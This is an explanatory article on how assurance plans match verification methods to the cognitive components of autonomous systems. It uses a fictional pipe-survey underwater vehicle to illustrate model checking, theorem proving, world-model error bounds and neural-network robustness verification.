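# How assurance plans choose verification methods for the cognitive components of autonomous systems

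## What an assurance plan is and which components it covers

An autonomous system is a machine or program that works out how to reach the goals people set for it, with little human intervention and in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. Examples include self-driving cars, mine-inspection drones and seabed survey vehicles. Before anyone relies on such a system, engineers need assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that the system has some stated property, such as keeping clear of people. An assurance plan records how they intend to get that confidence. It lists the methods they will apply to each component, the requirements they will check, how rigorous the work will be and what evidence they will accept.

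Assurance plans treat each component separately because the components have so little in common. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a report on a set of research workshops, gives the example of a vehicle whose control module may be formally verifiable, meaning that mathematical proof or exhaustive checking can show that a model or program satisfies a precisely stated property. The same vehicle may use a neural network to recognise objects, which would require statistical evidence, so one tool is unlikely to work for both components.

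### Autonomous systems and cognitive components

Engineers do not agree on what counts as autonomy. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for an IEEE working group, defines an autonomous system as one that makes its own decisions in pursuit of goals, with little human intervention, in a complex and unpredictable environment. By that definition, a robot on an assembly line is automated rather than autonomous, however sophisticated its movements, because its makers control its surroundings tightly enough to predict everything it will do. Nor does autonomy require much intelligence. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), notes that people value these systems because they can respond to situations no programmer anticipated,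 but that this ability also makes their behaviour hard to vouch for.

A cognitive component is a part of an autonomous system that perceives, models the world, decides, plans or learns, as distinct from motors, sensors and conventional control. Sources differ on whether to group perception with the other cognitive functions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026), the report of a 30-person workshop, draws on the LENS evaluation framework, which defines cognitive ability as interpreting the task and the environment well enough to act when either is uncertain. That includes planning, foreseeing the effects of actions and reasoning from uncertain data, but LENS rates perception separately. A white paper from fortiss, a German research institute, treats perception and decision-making together as the basis of what it calls autonomous/cognitive systems. The wider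 definition is more useful for assurance planning, since wrong output from a perception component can be enough to make a decision component fail.

An invented example makes this concrete. An underwater vehicle follows a pipe along the seabed and takes pictures of its condition. It must keep at least 2 metres from obstacles (the pipe and the seabed beneath it do not count), and it must surface when its battery reaches a reserve level. The vehicle and all its numbers are fictional. It has six parts that matter for assurance:

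- a sonar-image neural network, which labels regions of each sonar picture as pipe, obstacle or seabed;
- a world model, which combines those labels with depth, heading and speed into a map of what surrounds the vehicle;
- a rule-based decision agent, which picks the current goal: follow the pipe, go round an obstacle or surface;
- a path planner, which computes a route to that goal;
- a conventional controller, which turns the route into thruster commands;
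- a runtime guard, a simpler component that watches the others in operation and blocks or replaces unsafe actions.

The network, the world model, the agent and the planner are cognitive components. The assurance plan also covers the controller and the guard, which are not cognitive, because a good route does not help if the controller cannot follow it.

Farrell and colleagues describe a real vehicle closely resembling the example, from the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency. It follows pipes or cables and is built on BlueROV, a low-cost commercial platform. It must cope with ocean currents, patchy communications, no GPS and slow sensor updates. Researchers have verified the neural networks that divide its sonar images into classes, along with some aspects of the whole control loop's behaviour. Uncertainty about the environment and the vehicle's partial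 view of it remain on the workshop's list of open problems.

### Verification, validation and the main methods

Verification means checking that a system or component meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements, and the system built to them, serve the real purpose. Dstl expresses the difference as two questions, "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?" For the pipe vehicle, verification would mean checking that it keeps 2 metres from obstacles. Validation would mean checking whether 2 metres is enough and whether the pipe's owner can see a crack in the pictures it sends back, because a vehicle could meet all its requirements and still be no use to the person who paid for it.

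*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) reviews five families of verification method, among them model checking, theorem proving, runtime verification and systematic testing. With simulation added, the methods that come up most often are these:

- Model checking: software explores every possible execution of a model of the system, looking for one that breaks a requirement.
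- Theorem proving: an engineer, usually with software support, derives the requirement as a logical consequence of a mathematical description of the component.
- Simulation: engineers run a component, or the whole system, inside a computer model of its surroundings.
- Testing: engineers run the real software or hardware on chosen inputs and compare the results with what the requirement demands.
- Runtime monitoring: a separate program checks the system's behaviour against a requirement while the system is at work.

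A proof about a model applies to the real machine only to the extent that the model matches it. Leahy and colleagues note that engineers cannot formally verify many complex systems directly, and must either verify an abstraction of them or rely on testing.

### Whose trust, in which claim, at what confidence

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is the system's actual fitness to be relied on. People can easily trust a system that is not trustworthy, or switch off one that is.

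The most careful treatment of the distinction is Tate's *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021), written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions. The first two are that, when people use it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well and dependably avoids doing undesirable things. The third is that the people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly. Engineers tend to forget this third condition. Tate's example is software for interpreting medical images, which helped physicians identify cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection rates in clinical practice.

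Tate defines a system as assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. A system can therefore be trustworthy without being assured, if no one has good grounds for knowing that it is trustworthy. Tate compares today's machine learning with the early days of civil engineering, when builders often found it easier to put up a bridge than to work out how much weight it would bear. Whether a system is assured depends on whose trust the developers need, how much confidence the risks and benefits require, and how much confidence the evidence justifies.

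The question "can we trust it?" is too vague to plan around. The harbour authority that licenses the pipe survey wants high confidence that the vehicle will stay away from other people's moorings, and has no interest in picture quality. The pipe's owner wants to know that the survey will find damage. The crew need to judge well when to leave the vehicle alone and when to call it back, and they cannot learn this from test results alone. Tate argues that designers cannot "build in" trust at all, because people differ in how persuasive they find the same facts about a machine. For example, when American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it announced that the captain's wife was on the first flight, which might have reassured a nervous passenger but would not have helped a regulator assess the aircraft.

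Other authors define trustworthiness more broadly. Farrell and colleagues define it by four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. In *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 60 papers and standards and sorted the qualities they found into eight categories, ranging from functionality, the most objective, to ethics, the most subjective. These accounts conflict with Tate's less than they seem to, because his "undesirable things" could include unfairness or a breach of privacy. But because definitions vary, a promise to show that a system is "trustworthy" is indefinite until the plan's writers say which property they mean and who has to be convinced.

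### What such plans go by in practice

There is no standard document called an "assurance plan". In *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)*, Ward, Stanley and colleagues count more than 50 frameworks and over 500 reports on AI assurance and find no standardised approach among them.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an assurance plan as an artifact that documents the technical and management approach for establishing a system's assurance and for building the case for its top-level claim. That claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The paper was written by staff from the Pentagon's AI office, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. An earlier MITRE paper, *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris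 and colleagues, 2024), lists 13 items that an "AI Assurance Plan" should contain. Four concern management, such as who is responsible and by when, three describe the system, its testable requirements and its risks, and six cover maintaining assurance over the system's life through measures such as version control and monitoring. A second MITRE paper, also titled *AI Assurance* (2024), includes a plan template among the organisation's tools. Kapusta is an author of both frameworks, and the 2025 one acknowledges that it draws on MITRE's process, so their agreement is weak evidence that the term is used more widely.

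Both also address the system as a whole rather than its individual components. Robbins and colleagues list verification and validation as one of 13 items, and Kapusta and colleagues state that they prescribe no specific evaluation methods. The developer has to decide which method suits each component.

Other fields use older names for the same work. NASA's systems engineering handbook includes an outline for a "Verification and Validation Plan". The Aerospace Corporation's *Requirements Development*, a checklist for space programmes, refers to a "System Verification and Validation Plan" and to a cross-reference matrix, a table that pairs requirements with the means of verifying them. American defence programmes write a test and evaluation master plan. Safety engineers write a safety plan, and Robbins and colleagues describe their own document as related to it. These documents overlap but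 are not interchangeable. A safety plan may not cover how effective the system is, while Robbins and colleagues make effectiveness part of assurance.

### Dividing requirements among components

Developers need requirements before they can choose verification methods, but requirements are usually stated for the whole system rather than for its components. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Verifying this by driving is impractical. Under a standard statistical rule, showing such a rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million hours without an accident, or some 340 years of continuous running for a single car, and the car would be on the road unverified throughout. In conventional engineering, developers instead derive requirements for the sensors, actuators and control system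 that together ensure the safety level they want if all are met.

The pipe vehicle's 2-metre rule can be split in the same way. If the world model may misplace an obstacle by up to 0.6 metres and the controller may let the vehicle stray up to 0.4 metres from its route, the planner must keep its routes 2.0 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 3.0 metres from every obstacle on the map. The vehicle also needs room to stop. At its top speed of 1 metre per second, it travels 2 metres in the two seconds between a sonar echo and the start of braking, then another 1² / (2 × 0.25) = 2 metres while slowing at 0.25 metres per second squared. An obstacle dead ahead must therefore be on the map by the time it is 3.0 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 7.0 metres away. The designers round this up and require the neural network to report it at 8 metres.

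Developers need evidence both that each component meets its own requirement and that the requirements together are enough to secure the rule they came from. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy sets both as objectives in its online guidance. *2.2.4 Verification of requirements for SUDA elements* (sensing, understanding, deciding and acting) requires developers to show that each element of the architecture satisfies its safety requirements. *2.2.2.6 Validation of requirements on components* requires them to show that the requirements on a component are sufficient for what the element above it has to achieve. The entry for practical guidance on sufficiency reads "To be determined", which is representative of the field. Dstl likewise warns that requirements for a whole AI-based system translate into requirements for its parts much less precisely than in traditional systems,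 which makes it harder to combine the evidence afterwards.

Requirements such as "recognise an obstacle" cannot be added up the way distances can, and people also disagree about whether anyone can state them well enough to verify them.

### The entries of a plan

Once each component has its requirement, the plan needs an eight-field entry for each pair of component and requirement. No standard prescribes exactly these fields, but most of them have a precedent.

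The entry names the component, the requirement it must meet, and the assumptions under which it must meet it. Robbins and colleagues insist that the requirement be testable. Farrell and colleagues describe this pairing of requirement and assumptions as the assumption/guarantee style of specification, and a statement of this kind for one component is a component contract. The assumptions include the operating conditions, which are the range of environments and situations in which the system is designed to work. The entry then gives the verification method and its rigour. For example, Chance and colleagues would accept a single method for a low-risk quality and want several independent methods to agree for a high-risk one.

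The evidence field describes what the work must produce. Dstl advises looking for unfavourable evidence as well, and suspects that a team which finds none has not looked hard enough. The acceptance criterion sets, before the work starts, what result will satisfy the person who must be convinced. It also shows how much work is needed. For example, to accept a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, the network's assessors need about 3,000 independent encounters with obstacles and no misses. The last field states what triggers a repeat of the work. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies an unanticipated risk. Dstl is stricter about testing and wants it repeated after every change to data, algorithm or hardware.

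Here is the plan for the pipe vehicle, with the method column still blank. The rigour ratings are provisional and reflect only how bad a failure of each component would be.

| Component | Requirement | Assumptions | Method | Rigour | Evidence | Acceptance criterion | Trigger for repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar-image neural network | Report obstacles 0.3 m or wider before they come within 8 m | Sonar works; seabed is of a type in the survey area | | High | Misses, counted by size, range and seabed type | Fewer than 1 miss in 1,000, at 95% confidence | New training data, sonar or seabed type |
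| World model | Place each reported obstacle within 0.6 m of its true position relative to the vehicle | Network reports the obstacle in time; depth, heading and speed readings are accurate | | High | Position errors against known positions | No error above 0.6 m in the agreed scenarios | New navigation sensor or mapping software |
| Decision agent | Choose to surface whenever the battery is at or below reserve | Battery gauge is accurate to 2 percentage points | | High | The agent's choice in every situation at or below reserve | No situation in which it chooses another goal | Any change to the rules |
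| Path planner | Keep every route, including the ascent, 3.0 m from mapped obstacles | Map errors stay within 0.6 m | | High | Smallest clearance on each route | No route below 3.0 m; a failure signal when no route exists | New algorithm or higher top speed |
| Controller | Stay within 0.4 m of the route; stop within 2 m from top speed | Current below 0.5 m per second; thrusters work | | Medium | Deviation and stopping distance across the range of currents | Both limits hold throughout that range | New thruster, hull shape or payload |
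| Runtime guard | Stop the vehicle if a raw sonar echo comes from less than 5 m ahead; force an ascent if the battery is 5 points below reserve and the vehicle is not rising | Raw echoes are accurate to 0.1 m; the guard does not use the network's labels | | Highest | Response to every combination of echo distance, battery level and motion | Correct action within 0.5 seconds in every case | Any change to the guard or to the vehicle's stopping distance |

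The rows depend on each other. The planner assumes an error of no more than 0.6 metres, and the world model has to meet that limit. If a new navigation sensor lets the error grow to 0.9 metres, the vehicle can pass 1.7 metres from a rock even though the planner and the controller still meet their own requirements. A trigger in one row therefore has to reopen every row that assumes its result.

The guard's entry also has a gap that no verification method will close. Suppose the vehicle is still following the pipe with its battery 5 points below reserve, and its sonar picks up an echo from a rock 4 metres ahead. Both of the guard's conditions then hold, and the requirement does not specify whether the vehicle should stop where it is or rise. This is a validation question, and the operator has to answer it before anyone can verify the guard's behaviour in this case.

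## Choosing a method by how the component reasons

A planner can fill the empty method column by looking at how each component arrives at its output. The decision agent uses hand-written rules to pick one of three goals, so a program can try every case. The neural network labels a sonar picture by doing arithmetic on numbers learned in training, and nobody can list its cases. Advocates of heterogeneous verification, including Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis, Marie Farrell, Matt Luckcuck, Angelo Ferrando and Rafael Cardoso, want each component verified by the strongest method its form of reasoning allows.

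### Why mix methods

Components that work on explicit rules and facts are often easier to inspect and verify, as Farrell and colleagues note, but machine learning usually scales better. A vehicle that has to interpret sonar images needs some machine learning. If its developers verify it as a single block, they are limited to methods that work on its least tractable part. That leaves them with testing, which can never show that a bad behaviour is absent. If the vehicle consists of modules with clear interfaces, they can check the agent exhaustively, prove properties of the controller's motion, and rely on statistical evidence only for the network. This gives them much more confidence in the other parts without reducing their confidence in the network.

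Separating out the decision-maker also lets engineers verify its reasons. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* recommends building it as a rational agent, a program whose choices follow from explicit goals, beliefs and intentions. A belief here is information that the program has stored and acts on. Suppose two cars break the same speed limit, one because it has stored the wrong limit and the other because speeding was the only way it could find to avoid a crash. Engineers could not distinguish the two cases from the cars' speed records, but they could by examining the beliefs and goals behind each decision.

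Choosing methods this way assumes that the system can be divided into components. A single network that turns sonar images into thruster commands would have no separate agent or planner to verify. The approach also assumes that results about the components can be combined into a conclusion about the whole vehicle, which is disputed. The usual response is to keep the interfaces uniform while the methods vary. Farrell and colleagues describe work on a rover in which each subsystem has an assumption/guarantee statement in the same logic, and developers verify each subsystem with whatever technique suits it.

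### Three layers and five methods

The same 2020 framework divides autonomy into three layers. The reactions layer handles low-level feedback, as an autopilot does. The rules layer follows explicit rules for normal situations, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer, which the framework compares to airmanship, handles situations that the rules did not foresee, including whether to break a rule. A car uses this layer when it crosses to the wrong side of the road to pass an obstacle after establishing that the other lane is clear. Not every system needs all three layers. A robot vacuum cleaner has almost nothing in its principles layer, because switching itself off is an adequate response to almost any problem.

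Static analysis, one of the five methods the paper reviews, uses a tool to examine program code without running it and look for common faults, such as access to memory that the program never reserved. The table summarizes the paper's findings on each method's use.

| Method | Reactions layer | Rules layer | Principles layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Possible, but soon needs coarse abstractions or special techniques for continuous physics | Widely used | Used on agents' high-level and ethical decisions |
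| Theorem proving | Used for aerospace systems and the stability of controllers | Widely used | Rare |
| Static analysis | Needs techniques for continuous physics | Main area of use | Needs techniques for complex reasoning |
| Runtime verification (monitoring) | Used | Widely used | Used to monitor norms and ethical limits |
| Testing | Common | Common | No proposals known to the authors in 2020 |

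Only model checking and theorem proving can cover every behaviour, though only of the system's model. Runtime verification is the only formal method that works during a mission, but it covers only the current run. The paper warns against relying on it where a violation would be unacceptable even if detected. For example, a monitor could report a collision without preventing it.

For the pipe vehicle, the layers are only a rough guide to method, and the form of the reasoning is a better one. The controller belongs to the reactions layer and the agent to the rules layer. But the paper's vacuum cleaner example also puts sensing in the reactions layer, so the neural network and the thruster controller share a layer even though verifying the network requires thousands of labelled pictures and verifying the controller requires equations of motion.

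### Checking a decision agent

A simple robot's agent might have one rule to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow the path if it believes there is a path. Each rule looks sensible alone. The two beliefs can each be true or false, which gives four combinations.

| Believes there is an obstacle | Believes there is a path | Actions the rules call for |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
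| No | Yes | Follow the path |
| Yes | No | Stop |
| Yes | Yes | Stop, and follow the path |

The rules conflict in the last row, and the agent has no instruction about which to follow. A tester who tried only an obstacle without a path and a path without an obstacle would have seen correct behaviour both times.

A model checker finds the conflict automatically. It represents the agent as a set of states, each recording what the agent believes and is doing, with transitions between them. The engineer writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, eventually or next. Here the requirement would be "always, if the agent believes there is an obstacle, its next action is not to follow the path". The checker starts at the initial state and follows every transition until it finds no new states. If it reaches a state that breaks the requirement, it prints the route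 it took, called a counterexample, which shows the engineer what to fix. In this case, the agent comes to believe there is a path, follows it, comes to believe there is also an obstacle, and keeps following the path.

Changing the second rule to "follow the path if you believe there is one and do not believe there is an obstacle" makes the requirement hold in all four rows. The first row still has a fault because the agent has nothing to do and will stay where it is indefinitely. The obstacle requirement does not rule this out, since a robot that never moves satisfies it. The 2020 framework gives a larger-scale example, an air traffic system that prevents conflicts by grounding every aircraft. Engineers therefore also need to specify what the agent must do.

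The pipe vehicle's agent is only a little bigger, with three yes-or-no beliefs (pipe in view, obstacle ahead, battery at or below reserve) and three possible goals, which makes 8 × 3 = 24 states. But each further belief doubles the number of combinations, so 20 beliefs give over a million, and adding quantities such as depth or speed can soon make a model too large to analyse. Model checking therefore works much better for choices among a few options than for physical behaviour.

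The proof covers the agent's choices given its beliefs. If the network labels a rock as seabed, the agent never believes there is an obstacle, and it can follow the pipe into the rock without breaking the verified requirement. The battery rule shows how easily a requirement about the agent's beliefs can be confused with one about the vehicle itself. Suppose the reserve is 20 per cent and the rule is to surface whenever the gauge reads 20 or less. The checker confirms that the agent follows this rule. However, the plan's requirement is about the battery's actual charge, and it allows for a gauge error of 2 points. Once the engineer adds that error to the model, the checker finds a case where the battery is at 20, the gauge reads 22 and the agent carries on with the survey, so the rule has to trigger at 22.

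Engineers can also run this kind of search on the agent's actual code, which is called program model checking. This avoids the need to show that a model matches the program, but the check is slower and more complicated. The work on ethical decisions in the table used this approach. Researchers have also applied model checking to the decision-making of Care-O-bot, a domestic robot at the University of Hertfordshire, where groups of high-level rules control movement, speech and lights. People who live with the robot can define new behaviours for it, which a proof about the original rules would not cover. Farrell and colleagues report that the project provided verification support for those behaviours too.

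### Watching the assumptions after the proof

A model checker also needs a description of which events can happen in the surroundings. For the pipe vehicle, this might include the assumption that the first report of any obstacle comes at 8 metres or more. If an obstacle in the real sea is first reported closer than that, the proof does not apply, and the vehicle gives no sign of it.

Ferrando and colleagues (2021) address this by using the description twice. The assumptions about the environment first limit what the model checker has to explore, and then serve as a runtime monitor on the working system. The monitor reports any event that the assumptions exclude, so the operators know that the proof no longer covers their situation. The researchers tried the method on a cruise control and on a simulation of NASA's Curiosity Mars rover. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous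 Systems* had judged the example in earlier work on the same idea to be simpler than any real autonomous system. The newer trials are more ambitious, but a simulated rover is still far from one operating on Mars.

On the pipe vehicle, such a monitor would log any obstacle first reported at 5 metres. A single entry would show that the network had missed its requirement and that the calculation of stopping room did not cover the encounter. The monitor would not stop the vehicle, because the runtime guard does that.

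### Proving things about a controller and a planner

The controller deals in continuous quantities, so its cases cannot be enumerated. Theorem proving can handle these quantities because one proof can cover infinitely many values. For example, the requirement to stop within 2 metres becomes the claim that the stopping distance v² / 2a is at most 2 metres for every speed v up to 1 metre per second and every deceleration a of at least 0.25 metres per second squared. This is true because v² is at most 1 and 2a is at least 0.5, so the ratio cannot exceed 2.

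Real proofs run much longer, and a program called a proof assistant checks them. The engineer supplies the definitions, axioms and theorem and builds the argument step by step, while the assistant fills in some routine deductions and rejects any step that does not follow. A failed proof gives no counterexample, so the engineer has to work out what went wrong from where the argument got stuck. When the design changes, the assistant can often replay the old proof, leaving the engineer to repair only the steps that no longer work.

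One axiom of the proof is that the thrusters can slow the vehicle at 0.25 metres per second squared in a current. Logic cannot show that this is true, so the developers need tank tests to support it.

A path planner is harder to verify because it may search through thousands of candidate routes by methods that are hard to reason about. Developers can avoid most of this difficulty by making the planner run a clearance check on every candidate before returning it. They can then prove that any route the planner returns stays at least 3.0 metres from every mapped obstacle, by proving that the program returns a route only if it passes the check and that the check's geometry is correct.

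Mistakes that are easy to miss tend to be in the geometry. Suppose a straight route runs from (0, 0) to (10, 0), in metres, with a rock at (5, 1). A careless check might measure only from the two ends of the route, find that the rock is 5.1 metres from each, and accept the route even though it passes 1 metre from the rock. Tests with rocks near the ends would not reveal the error. Attempting a proof would, because the engineer would have to show that the measured distance is the smallest along the whole route, and would find that it is not.

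If no safe route exists, no candidate can pass the check, so the planner will signal failure provided that its search always ends, which the engineer also has to prove. The theorem does not show how often the planner gives up when a good route exists, so the developers need to measure this in simulation on many different maps.

### Bounding the errors of a world model

The world model estimates where things are from readings that are all slightly wrong. Its error must be no more than 0.6 metres, and checking this partly involves adding up the worst cases. If the heading can drift by 2 degrees between sonar updates, an obstacle 8 metres away can appear about 0.28 metres from its true position. The echo itself may be off by 0.1 metres. A speed error of 0.1 metres per second would add another 0.2 metres if updates are two seconds apart. The total is 0.58 metres, which just meets the requirement.

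The requirement fails if a rock drops out of view for five seconds, because the speed error alone grows to 0.5 metres and the total error to 0.88. The designers must either enlarge old obstacles on the map or make the vehicle slow down.

This arithmetic doesn't show whether the world model has matched the right echo to the right rock. The model might merge two rocks into one, or delete a real obstacle after one missed label. Simulation can test for such mistakes because the true positions are known, and trials among objects at surveyed positions can then check the simulation. A probabilistic model checker may help determine how often the map loses an obstacle, since it calculates the likelihood of reaching a bad state instead of only whether one is reachable.

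### What verifiers can prove about a neural network

The property that researchers most often try to prove about a neural network is local robustness. Take a picture x₀ that the network correctly assigns to class c, and write S(x, k) for the score it gives class k on picture x. The network's answer is the class with the highest score. It is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

S(x, c) > S(x, j) for every class j other than c and every picture x in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of x₀ by at most ε.

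Robustness means that no small change to the pixels, however chosen, can change the network's answer. Networks often lack this property. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, recall the discovery that a barely perceptible change to a picture can make a well-trained network misclassify it. Testing cannot prove robustness, because even a tiny bound ε on the change allows far too many pictures to try.

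Verifiers work with ranges instead of single values. For example, a neuron might have output y = max(0, 2a − b), where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The smallest value of 2a − b is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Both are positive, so taking the maximum with zero changes nothing, and y lies in [0.5, 1.1]. If y must exceed 0.4, this one calculation proves that it does for every permitted input. The verifier then feeds the range into the next layer and repeats the process until it reaches the output.

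Ranges don't record how values depend on shared inputs, so combining them can give bounds that are too loose. Suppose the network also has a neuron z = max(0, a + b), which lies in [0.5, 0.9], and y − z must stay above −0.35. The true minimum of y − z is −0.2, but subtracting the ranges gives 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, which appears to break the requirement. This calculation combines the smallest y, which needs a small a, with the largest z, which needs a large a. The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the range of a, a method called branch and bound. The lower bound is −0.3 for a between 0.4 and 0.5 and −0.2 for a between 0.5 and 0.6, and both satisfy the requirement. Linear bound propagation also gives tighter bounds than plain ranges, because it passes on formulas in a and b instead of just numbers and so loses less information.

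*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks used to test verification tools in an annual competition. A small aircraft collision-avoidance network has 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), several image classifiers have between 2 and 4 million, and the largest network has 138 million. Besides size, a complex design can also be an obstacle. The team that submitted two vision transformers, which are more complex, cut them down to between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters so that the tools could handle them.

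The networks in the next round covered the same range. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems within the time limits, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The tool combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

The score of 94 per cent comes from narrow problems, so it does not show that verification is nearly solved. Many of the problems concern small changes to one picture. One set, for indoor robots, tests whether the answer stays the same when the camera moves a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas the pipe vehicle can travel a metre in a second. The object-detection problems, which come closest to what the vehicle needs, use a cut-down network and pictures 52 pixels square. Kaulen also ran the winning tool on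 60,000 robustness questions about six classifiers trained to be provably robust, allowing 1,000 seconds for each question. The tool ran out of time on 5 per cent of the questions overall and on 14 per cent for one network. Another of the six labelled 57 per cent of its test pictures correctly, but the tool could prove that the correct label would survive small changes for only 35 per cent.

Verifiers also have bugs. The 2026 competition's organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. They hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check. Until then, a sensible plan would require two independent verifiers to check any important result.

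Networks that control a machine pose another difficulty because each output changes the next input. Sasaki and colleagues compare four tools on 12 such systems, including a car that must keep its distance when the vehicle ahead suddenly slows. For this system, the tools must jointly bound the motion of both cars and the network's output over five seconds. The car's controller has five layers of 20 neurons each, which makes it tiny compared with an image classifier.

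The 3,000 test encounters have to be the main evidence about the pipe vehicle's network, because its requirement concerns the sonar pictures it will receive at sea, and nobody can yet write down what makes a region of such a picture an obstacle. Robustness proofs can support the tests by showing that slight sensor noise will not make the network label particular rocks as seabed. At least one competition tool, NNV, handles networks that label regions of a picture, and for larger networks it offers a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees.

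### A trial on a debris-removal robot

Farrell and colleagues summarise a study that applied several verification methods to one robot, a spacecraft arm meant to grasp dead satellites and other debris. The arm has to find a suitable grasping point by camera, take hold of the object and pull it in without a collision. Its software already existed and had not been designed with verification in mind.

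The researchers described the hardware and software in AADL, a language for system architecture. They wrote 20 requirements in FRET, a tool that accepts restricted English and gives each sentence a precise meaning in time. The requirements included producing a valid three-dimensional image, choosing the best grasping point, touching the object in the right place and applying the right force. They then used Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier, to prove properties of the software, and ROSMonitoring to monitor the robot as it ran in simulation and on a physical testbed.

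The monitors could detect faults that the researchers injected. The physical tests also exposed requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation but did not fit the limits of the real hardware. This supports mixing methods, since a proof about the software could not have revealed those limits. The study also shows that the approach can work on software written without verification in mind. But it covered only one robot, and the summary includes no comparison with a team that spent the same effort on testing alone.

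### Criteria for matching a technique to a system

At the June 2024 workshop behind their report, Farrell and colleagues tried to make the choice of technique more systematic. One sub-group proposed ten criteria for describing a system:

- how open its environment is;
- risk, meaning the severity of a failure multiplied by its probability;
- how much the environment, requirements and implementation will change;
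- software complexity;
- hardware complexity;
- perception complexity;
- how strict the regulation is;
- how uncertain the developers are about the environment;
- how much control a human has;
- how quickly a human would have to take over.

The sub-group also asked which kinds of property each system needs, among them safety, security, fairness and liveness (that something good eventually happens). It scored the workshop's case studies from 0 to 5 on every criterion and drew each as a radar plot, a chart with one axis per criterion. If someone scored the verification techniques in the same way, developers could lay a technique's plot over a system's to see whether the technique fits.

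So far nobody at the workshop has scored the techniques, and the sub-group calls its scores for the systems subjective. Some criteria also do little to distinguish the systems. Every case study scored 4 or 5 for risk and 2 or 3 for change, though scores for take-over time and regulation varied widely. The workshop report suggests bounded model checking, which searches only a limited number of steps ahead, as an example of a good match for complex perception. This match is doubtful because a model checker needs a precise property to check, and the same chapter says that languages for specifying perception have yet to be developed.

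The larger problem for an assurance plan is that the scores describe whole systems. The pipe vehicle works in an open and uncertain environment, yet its decision agent deals with three beliefs in all sea conditions. The criteria would be more useful if each component were scored separately. The network, for instance, would score high on change because it may need retraining for every new type of seabed, while the guard would score low. Developers should prefer methods that are cheap to repeat for components that score high on change. Rerunning a model checker costs very little, while repeating thousands of encounters at sea could cost more than the vehicle.

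### The vehicle's method column

The plan can now specify a verification method for each component, based on how the component reasons and what its acceptance criterion requires.

| Component | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar-image neural network | Testing on about 3,000 independent obstacle encounters; robustness verification around selected pictures | The requirement is a miss rate in real conditions, and proofs reach only small changes to known pictures |
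| World model | Worst-case error calculation; simulation; trials with objects at surveyed positions | The calculation bounds the errors of measurement, and the trials look for wrongly matched echoes |
| Decision agent | Program model checking, with the gauge error in the model | There are few enough beliefs and goals to check every combination |
| Path planner | Theorem proving for the clearance check and for the search always ending; simulation on varied maps | The proof covers every route returned, and simulation shows how often the planner gives up needlessly |
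| Controller | Theorem proving on the equations of motion; tank tests across the range of currents | Speeds and currents vary continuously, and the equations need checking against the real hull |
| Runtime guard | Model checking of every combination, including timing; static analysis of the code; bench tests of response time | It is small, and the vehicle relies on it when the other components fail |

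Monitors for the main assumptions, such as the current and the distance at which obstacles first appear, would run alongside all of these.

### Cost and scarce expertise

Following the table is demanding for a small company, which would need people who can write temporal logic, use a proof assistant, and run a neural-network verifier and know when to doubt its results. The 2020 framework acknowledges much of this difficulty, saying that theorem proving demands the most experience of any method it reviews and that setting up a proof is difficult even for trained experts. Model checking runs automatically once someone has written the model and the requirement, but writing these is the main bottleneck. Because of the cost, even the railway industry, which has a long tradition of formal methods, reserves formal verification for the most critical functions, chiefly signalling and braking.

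Some of the cost is falling. One entrant in the 2026 competition submitted a deliberately simple tool to show how much non-specialists could manage, and it settled 1,551 of the 3,373 problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its makers built it in two months, mostly with Anthropic's AI coding assistant, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. But one of the makers, Stanley Bak, had already built another verifier and is an author of the competition report, so he knew what to ask for and how to recognise a wrong result. The competition also supplied every requirement. Vibecheck is good evidence that tools will become cheaper, but it does little to show that a company without specialists could decide what to prove.

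Heterogeneous verification uses the strongest method that justifies its effort for each component, which is not always a proof. According to the framework, formal techniques are often not worth the effort on a robot vacuum cleaner. A pipe-survey company with only one specialist should put that person on the decision agent and the guard, where a small model can be checked exhaustively. It could then test the controller in the tank instead of proving it correct, and accept lower confidence about any combination of speed and current it did not try.

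## Choosing methods by criticality and stage of development

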